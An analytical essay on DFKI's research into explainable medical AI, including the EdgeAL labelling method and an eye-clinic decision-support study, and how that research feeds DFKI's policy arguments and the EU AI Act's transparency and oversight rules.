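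The network first trains on about 2% of the data. It then processes each remaining scan several times with random parts of the network switched off, and the software averages the results into a probability $P(c)$ for each tissue class $c$ at each pixel. An edge filter gives every pixel a strength $S$ between 0 and 1. The software combines the two:

$$\phi(c) = \frac{e^{P(c)\,S}}{\sum_k e^{P(k)\,S}}$$

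Next it calculates the entropy of $\phi$, which is highest when all classes are equally likely, and the divergence between $P$ and $\phi$. It divides the scans into small patches and finds those with high entropy. Among the patches that overlap with these high-entropy patches, it selects the ones with the greatest divergence. An expert labels the selected patches, the network trains again from scratch, and the cycle repeats.

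The published formulas don't quite match this aim. Where a scan has no edge, $S$ is 0 and $\phi$ is the same for every class, so flat areas get the maximum entropy whatever the network predicted. Where the network assigns every class the same probability, $P$ and $\phi$ are identical and the divergence is zero, so the most uncertain pixels rank last in the final selection. EdgeAL may still select useful patches, but unless the code differs from the formulas, uncertainty at edges is probably not the reason.

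Kadir and colleagues write in their abstract that they "achieved a 99% dice score" on three public datasets with between 2.3% and 12% of the labels, meaning 99% of the score with full labelling. The Dice score, like the Jaccard index, measures overlap, but it is calculated as twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. On the Duke dataset, the network's average Dice score was 0.82 with either 12% or all of the labels.

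That is still a large reduction in labelling. The competing methods in the same cross-validation scored between 0.44 and 0.54 with 12% of the labels. But Duke contains only 100 scans from 10 patients, and the labels came from existing annotations rather than from doctors at work. A doctor may need to study the whole scan before labelling one patch of it, so labelling 12% of the area could take much more than 12% of the time.

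### Eleven ophthalmologists try a prototype

EdgeAL was part of Ophthalmo-AI, DFKI's project on diabetic retinopathy and age-related macular degeneration, which ran from March 2021 to March 2024. The project also contributed to a clinical decision support system, software that gives doctors analyses, forecasts or treatment recommendations for a patient. Leist, Profitlich and colleagues tested the system with 11 ophthalmologists, nine of them assistant doctors, at one eye clinic in Sulzbach (*Towards Trustable Intelligent Clinical Decision Support Systems*, 2025).

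The prototype had three components that the researchers presented as AI:

- A neural network outlined retinal layers and fluid on OCT scans. Its average Dice score was 0.66.
- A recommendation component advised whether to inject medication into the eye, and which one. It agreed with past decisions about 60% of the time on treatment and 85% on the choice of medication.
- A set of neural networks forecast the patient's visual acuity for up to a year.

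The recommendation component followed if-then rules modelled on clinical guidelines and was not a learning system. The researchers did not tell the participants this beforehand.

Each doctor reviewed a patient's history and treatment, analysed OCT scans, and decided on a treatment. They thought aloud while working and answered questions after each of the three tasks. Ten of them also filled in a standard usability questionnaire. The average score was 81.75 out of 100, which counts as good. Most liked having patient records and scans in one place, a benefit that has little to do with AI.

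All 11 doctors at first ignored both the recommendation and the forecast when deciding on a treatment. Leist and colleagues interpret this as distrust. It could equally be good practice, since doctors who decide before reading the software's advice are less likely to adopt its mistakes. Several doctors said that disagreeing with the software would make them check a case more thoroughly.

After the researchers explained how the recommendation and forecast worked, four doctors said they trusted the recommendation more. One of them said it is easier to rely on a system that decides much as he or she would. Only one was willing to include the forecast in a decision, and the senior doctor compared forecasting to "reading coffee grounds".

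The researchers conclude that trust falls as the output becomes more abstract relative to the input. An outline of fluid lies directly on the scan, while a forecast combines many past visits into a number for a future date. But the components also differ in how easily a doctor can check them. A doctor can compare the outline with the scan in seconds but must wait months to check the forecast. The study doesn't separate the effect of abstraction on trust from the effect of ease of checking.

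Leist and colleagues offer three guidelines for such systems:

1. Remind users that AI is non-deterministic and has limits, so that they don't reject it after one error.
2. Explain components whose output is far removed from their input, in enough detail for users to check the result.
3. Offer quick, optional ways to give feedback.

The second guideline fits the interviews well, but the first is doubtful. It responds to the senior doctor's reasonable worry that a mistake in the computation would recur on every scan. If-then rules give the same output for the same input, and a trained network normally does too, so its errors can be systematic. Telling doctors otherwise might restore unwarranted trust in the system.

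The study has other limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. The prototype was slow. The researchers did not time the tasks or compare the prototype directly with the clinic's usual software, so the gains in efficiency are only the doctors' impressions. They also did not measure trust with a questionnaire or test whether doctors made better decisions with the system.

### Does giving feedback raise trust?

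Seven of the 11 doctors said a feedback function would increase their trust in the system. Two of these seven also said doctors wouldn't use it, because "the time just is not there". The prototype had no such function, and the interviewers raised the idea, so the answers show what doctors expect rather than what happens when they correct a model.

An earlier experiment by Honeycutt and others found that giving feedback lowers trust. Leist and colleagues suggest this was because participants had to correct every error, whereas doctors could choose whether to.

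*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) has since extended that experiment. The researchers showed 107 online participants a simulated face detector that was right 80% of the time. Some participants only marked its answers as right or wrong, while others also redrew the boxes around faces. Those who redrew boxes had a worse impression of how the system changed over time, although its accuracy stayed constant. The researchers also report lower trust, but the difference was not statistically significant in this experiment.

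When other participants chose the words that best indicated a text's topic, giving feedback had no such negative effect. Honeycutt and colleagues think this is because people who fix an obvious error remember it, while people who adjust a matter of opinion feel that they are shaping the system. Outlining fluid on an OCT scan is closer to drawing a box around a face than to choosing topic words, so a feedback function for these scans could improve the network and still leave doctors with a lower opinion of it, even if its use is optional.

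### Explanations and experience

Seven of the ophthalmologists said they would come to trust the system by using it. Jessica Rahman and colleagues (2026) report a similar finding in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, based on interviews with 14 Australian intensive-care doctors and nurses. They showed the clinicians a prototype that predicts when a patient will deteriorate, with two explanations that partly conflicted. Few of the clinicians minded the conflict as long as the prediction was correct. The researchers conclude that explanations matter most when clinicians first use a system, and less as they gain experience with it.

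None of these clinicians used the prototype over months, so the decline is expected rather than observed. They also saw only correct predictions, where a poor explanation does the least harm.

If the expectation is right, it is a problem for explanatory interactive learning, which depends on someone noticing when a model gets the right answer for the wrong reason. Experienced doctors are the best people to notice this, but they may be the first to stop reading the explanations. A network that had learned to recognise a clinic's scanner instead of the disease could then go uncorrected until the clinic replaced the scanner.

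## How the research enters DFKI's policy arguments

DFKI's leading researchers argue that Europe should build AI whose decisions people can understand, because people will then trust it and use it. They made this case in a 2022 article, a 2025 joint statement and a 2026 interview, none of which cites an experiment on explanations.

### The argument in steps

Antonio Krüger (2022), DFKI's chief executive, wrote *Transparent AI as a success factor for the EU* for a newspaper supplement that accompanied an AI conference in Essen. He argues that people who use AI don't need to know the mathematics of neural networks, as long as they can judge whether a tool is fit for the job. He compares AI to a hair dryer, whose owner needs to know how to handle it but not how a power station works.

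The argument starts with sensitive uses of AI, where people most need to understand decisions because mistakes do serious harm. Rolf Drechsler, who heads DFKI's Cyber-Physical Systems department, gives medicine and research as examples in an interview with Wenke (2026), in *Erklärbare KI*. He warns that invented facts can have grave consequences in these fields and can damage trust in them.

Krüger then argues that transparency creates trust, because people who can follow what a tool does now can work out what to expect of it later.

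Krüger also expects the European market to profit enormously from transparent AI products. In *AI Action Summit*, DFKI's statement on the Paris summit of February 2025, he and fellow DFKI researchers Dengel, Kersting and Philipp Slusallek call trust mechanisms and clear rules a prerequisite for broad acceptance. They expect Europe to take a leading position in trustworthy AI.

The first step is convincing, but Krüger himself describes cases where an explanation adds little. People who dictate a message know what they said, so they can check the text without knowing how the software produced it. In a self-driving car, the software has to act before a passenger could approve anything, so the passenger has to trust it blindly. An explanation would come too late to help, so the passenger needs someone to have tested the car properly beforehand.

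The second step is weaker. Krüger wants transparency to make people realistic about their tools, but realism should sometimes lower trust. A dermatologist who learns that a network often mistakes blue moles for melanomas should trust it less on blue moles. In the 2024 experiment with 116 clinicians, explanations raised trust but barely changed accuracy, so they can evidently raise trust without improving judgement enough to justify it.

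The third step has the least evidence. Wenke opens her article by observing that AI is already part of everyday life, although how it reaches decisions is often unclear. Everyday users, at least, have therefore adopted AI without waiting for transparency. Hospitals may demand more, but Krüger gives no figures for any market.

In *Vertrauenswürdige KI Made in Germany und Europe*, Krokowski and Hirsch-Kreinsen (2022) ask whether trustworthy AI is a real distinguishing feature or a sales trick. They draw partly on 16 interviews with AI experts from business and science. One AI scientist told them the trustworthy AI policy could give Europe more time, because it makes entering the market expensive for outsiders. European companies would then gain even if no customer preferred a transparent product.

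### The case for neuro-explicit AI

The 2025 statement also proposes a technical solution, neuro-explicit AI, which is DFKI's term for systems that combine neural networks with explicit knowledge and logical inference. Krüger and his co-authors present it as the European alternative to the American strategy of building ever larger generative models. They write that such models "do not master deep symbolic generalisation" and are weak in transparency, explainability and security. They attribute this criticism to "European research" but name no study.

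In the melanoma system that the DKFZ tested in 2024, roughly speaking, a neural network detects features and a fixed rule turns them into a diagnosis. Anyone can check the rule, but if the network mistakes a hair for a streak, the rule is applied to the wrong feature. If the network is right about each of two features 80% of the time, and its errors are independent, it is right about both only 64% of the time, however sound the rule is.

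Explicit rules don't guarantee trust either. All 11 doctors at first ignored the treatment recommendations in DFKI's eye-clinic prototype, even though the recommendations came entirely from if-then rules.

Drechsler's related idea is for a system to explain the whole situation to itself before it decides. Current systems decide first and then explain the decision with probabilities. Rules could limit how the system may act. He compares today's models to people who act on a gut feeling, and points out that people can usually give a logical argument when asked why. But people can also make up that argument afterwards, which makes the comparison less reassuring.

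Formal proof offers more than an explanation. DFKI's *Trustworthy AI* describes the VeryHuman project, in which researchers build an abstract mathematical model of how a humanoid robot walks and prove that the robot behaves safely. DFKI writes that the proof holds "in any situation", but it can only hold in situations that the model represents. If the model leaves out wet floors, for example, the proof doesn't show that the robot is safe on them.

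The claim about generative models now looks wrong. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's generative AI model, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). If a model that can do this lacks "deep symbolic generalisation", it is hard to see what the phrase could mean. Krüger and his co-authors wrote 21 months earlier, but by calling the limitations fundamental they made a claim about later models too.

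The same proof supports the other half of their case. Lean checks the result by explicit rules of logic, so nobody has to trust Claude. A neural network that proposes a proof and a formal checker that accepts or rejects it are a good example of neuro-explicit AI. But the example comes from an American company that builds generative models, so formal checking looks more like an addition to those models than an alternative to them.

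The proof also shows that a result can be verifiable without being explainable, although the 2025 statement treats the two properties as a pair. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities, the proof was 17 million lines long when Alpöge released it. A computer can check every line, but no person could read them all, let alone learn from them why the hypothesis is true. Even checking is harder in medicine, because Lean compares a proof with a precisely stated theorem, and nobody has a precise definition of melanoma in terms of pixels.

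### What the AI Act requires

According to DFKI's 2025 statement, "the AI Act explicitly demands transparency and explainability as cornerstones of trustworthy AI". The AI Act is the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Its strictest rules apply to high-risk systems. These are the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and the regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

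| | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | Providers must make high-risk systems transparent to the organisations that use them | 2 December 2027 (Annex III), 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| Article 14 | Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them | Same dates as Article 13 |
| Article 86 | Organisations must explain certain decisions to the people affected | 2 August 2026 |

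Under the European Commission's current text of *Article 13*, the Act requires a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". A deployer is an organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital. The provider must supply instructions that state the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks. The instructions must also describe the system's ability to explain its output, but only "where applicable". A provider could therefore comply with a conventional neural network and good documentation.

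According to the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, the people who supervise a system must be able to interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The article mentions interpretation tools only as an example of what can help. Article 14 fits the clinical evidence better than DFKI's argument does, because it treats excessive trust as a risk.

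The word "explainability" appears in the Act's recitals, which give the reasons for the Act but create no duties of their own. One recital describes transparency as including "appropriate traceability and explainability". Another, *Recital 72* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, says that deployers should be able to understand how a high-risk system works. DFKI's sentence fairly summarizes these aims but overstates the duties in Articles 13 and 14.

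Article 86 comes closest to a right to an explanation. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, it covers decisions that are based on the output of an Annex III system, except for one category of these systems, and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The person can ask the deployer about the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A bank could answer that it rejected a loan because of low income and two missed payments, and that software calculated the score. It would not have to show how the network weighed these factors.

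The right also does not cover the field in which DFKI has done most of its work on explanations. A skin cancer classifier would normally be high-risk under Annex I as a medical device, so Article 86 would not entitle a patient to an explanation of its diagnosis. A contributor to AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, also expects Article 86 to have limited practical effect because EU data protection law already contains a similar right.

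The dates in the table come from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment that postponed most of the rules on high-risk systems. Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the amendment did not postpone, so it applies from the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. It is less clear what the right can achieve before December 2027, because the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk does not apply until then.

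The amendment could also narrow the duties for products. As Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows, the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where existing product law protects people equally well, and it may limit Articles 13 and 14 in those areas. For machinery, the Commission must write matching requirements into separate legislation. A network that only detects defective metal parts, like the one Kersting's group corrected, would probably fall outside the high-risk rules, because the amendment does not count ordinary quality control as a safety function.

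There is also no agreed test yet of what "sufficiently transparent" means. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). In October 2026 they published the first standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

None of this shows that DFKI influenced the law. DFKI's 2025 statement cites the Act in support of its research programme but does not claim credit for the wording. By contrast, BEUC, a European consumer organisation, says in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that it successfully called for the right in Article 86.

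### An ethics assessment of the skin classifier

The best-documented link between DFKI's explanation research and policy is the use of policy guidelines to assess DFKI software. Zicari and colleagues (2021), in *Co-Design of a Trustworthy AI System in Healthcare*, examined ExAID, the DFKI software that explains skin-lesion diagnoses in dermatologists' terms. They used the 2019 guidelines for trustworthy AI from an expert group set up by the European Commission. The guidelines list seven requirements, including human oversight, technical robustness and transparency.

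Thirty-five experts, including doctors, philosophers, lawyers and engineers, met the DFKI team in three online workshops. They first asked whether anyone needed the system. Small groups then worked separately on its medical, technical, ethical and legal problems before comparing results.

Some of the problems had little to do with explanations. The training photos included no darker skin, so the system was suitable only for the three lightest of six standard skin types. They also included no lesions on nails or genitals. ExAID's text doesn't mention such gaps, and a list of streaks and globules looks just as convincing when the skin is unlike any in the training data.

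Panel members raised two objections to the explanations themselves. Dermatologists pointed out that their profession has no uniformly agreed criteria for reading dermatoscopic images, and that many colleagues learn the method from weekend courses or books. An explanation in expert terms works less well if experts use those terms differently. Patient representatives on the panel wanted everyday language instead of medical terms.

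Specialists in evidence-based medicine raised the problem of overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have harmed the patient. They cited an Australian estimate that more than half of the melanomas diagnosed in 2012 were overdiagnosed. A system could explain each of these diagnoses correctly and still lead to needless surgery.

The discussions prompted the DFKI team to redefine the main aim of the system. Policy guidelines thus affected a specific piece of research, which can't be shown for most of DFKI's policy activities. Zicari and colleagues go too far when they write that their method "ensures trustworthiness" in the early design phase, because nobody had run a clinical trial and the team had yet to build and validate a revised design. The paper also doesn't show that anything learned from ExAID changed the guidelines.

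### Test criteria and guarantees

MISSION KI, an initiative of Germany's Federal Ministry of Digital and Transport, uses DFKI's methods more directly. It aims to turn qualities such as transparency and non-discrimination into measurable test criteria. DFKI says its researchers are working on one platform that recommends suitable technologies to developers and another that tests finished systems. The researchers plan to try out the methods on five medical applications that DFKI is developing with partners.

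The project page doesn't cite any of DFKI's studies of explanations, but those studies show how hard the task is. A test that scored heatmaps by their overlap with experts' markings would be easy to run, but developers could train a network just to raise its score. Planting a known shortcut in the training data, as in the clothing experiment, would make a better test.

CERTAIN, a European research centre for trusted AI in which DFKI takes part, sorts its work into four types of guarantee. "Guarantees by Design" come from built-in safeguards, and "Guarantees by Tools" come from testing. "Guarantees by Insight" come from visualisation and analysis that help people understand a system, and "Guarantees by Interaction" come from human feedback during learning. The last two are close to explainable AI and interactive machine learning.

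"Guarantee" is too strong a word for either heatmaps or expert feedback. Heatmaps can mislead, and an expert's feedback only partly corrected the metal-press network's reliance on a shortcut. DFKI's description of CERTAIN repeats the theme of this research but cites no results.

DFKI's 2025 press release *AI Safety Report erscheint als Auftakt zum AI Action Summit in Paris* links CERTAIN to a paper on human oversight. The paper examines when a person can intervene in a running system and what technical and other conditions this requires. Article 14 of the EU AI Act also covers human oversight, but DFKI doesn't say that lawmakers used the paper.

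### Advice to governments and doctors

The same press release announced the International AI Safety Report, a review of general-purpose AI initiated by the British government. Krüger, the German government's appointed representative, was one of the 96 experts involved. He used the occasion to recommend neurosymbolic systems, which combine data-driven components with formalised knowledge. The release documents Krüger's expertise and role. It also lists three papers as examples of DFKI's own research, but doesn't say that the international report relied on them.

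On 25 June 2024, Sonntag spoke to the German Medical Association, which was collecting outside views for its position on AI in healthcare. The association asked its experts about likely applications, risks and the need for regulation. In its notice of the talk, DFKI mentions neither a study he presented nor any effect on the association's position.

In September 2026 he spoke at the German–Korean Forum in Eschborn about bringing medical AI into clinics. The discussion identified five areas for cooperation:

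- common benchmarks with clinically meaningful criteria
- validation across hospitals
- data use that protects privacy
- evaluation of people and AI working together
- dialogue between regulators on evidence and long-term monitoring

Explainability is not one of the five areas, but the fourth covers decision quality, workload, trust, usability and safety. It therefore includes the main thing missing from DFKI's study of ophthalmologists, which did not measure whether doctors made better decisions. The two overlap in theme, but DFKI doesn't report that the forum cited the study. The forum forwards its recommendations to both governments, and DFKI concludes that the discussion "feeds directly into the bilateral policy dialogue", but this doesn't establish that the governments act on the advice.

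Politicians have also seen some of the research first-hand. Sonntag's department exhibited its ophthalmology prototype at the 2026 Hannover Messe trade fair to visitors including the Dutch education minister, Berlin's senator for science and two members of the German parliament. A demonstration can show what such a system does, but not whether it improves treatment.

### DFKI's interest in testing

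One objection to DFKI's policy role is that the centre may benefit from its own advice. Government and industry fund it, and in 2024 Sonntag's department had research grants from Google and Accenture. If tests for trustworthy AI become a legal or commercial requirement, institutes that develop them can expect more projects. DFKI runs a quality centre in Kaiserslautern with MISSION KI, and DFKI's web page on trustworthy AI invites companies to get in touch.

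The reply is that such work needs technical expertise. A lawyer can require a system to be transparent, but only someone who has worked with heatmaps will know that a convincing one may reveal little about the network. Institutes with that knowledge often develop AI systems themselves. DFKI is also a non-profit organisation. Krüger warned in 2022 that excessive regulation would be a disaster for Europe's knowledge economy, and in 2025 he asked for more investment in safety technology rather than reliance on regulation alone.

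This reply justifies consulting DFKI, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest. Non-profit institutes need grants too, and DFKI would benefit from more investment in safety technology. The conflict is most obvious in MISSION KI, where DFKI is helping to develop both the tests and the five medical applications they will be tried on. Publishing the criteria, data and results would let an institute with no stake in the applications repeat the tests.
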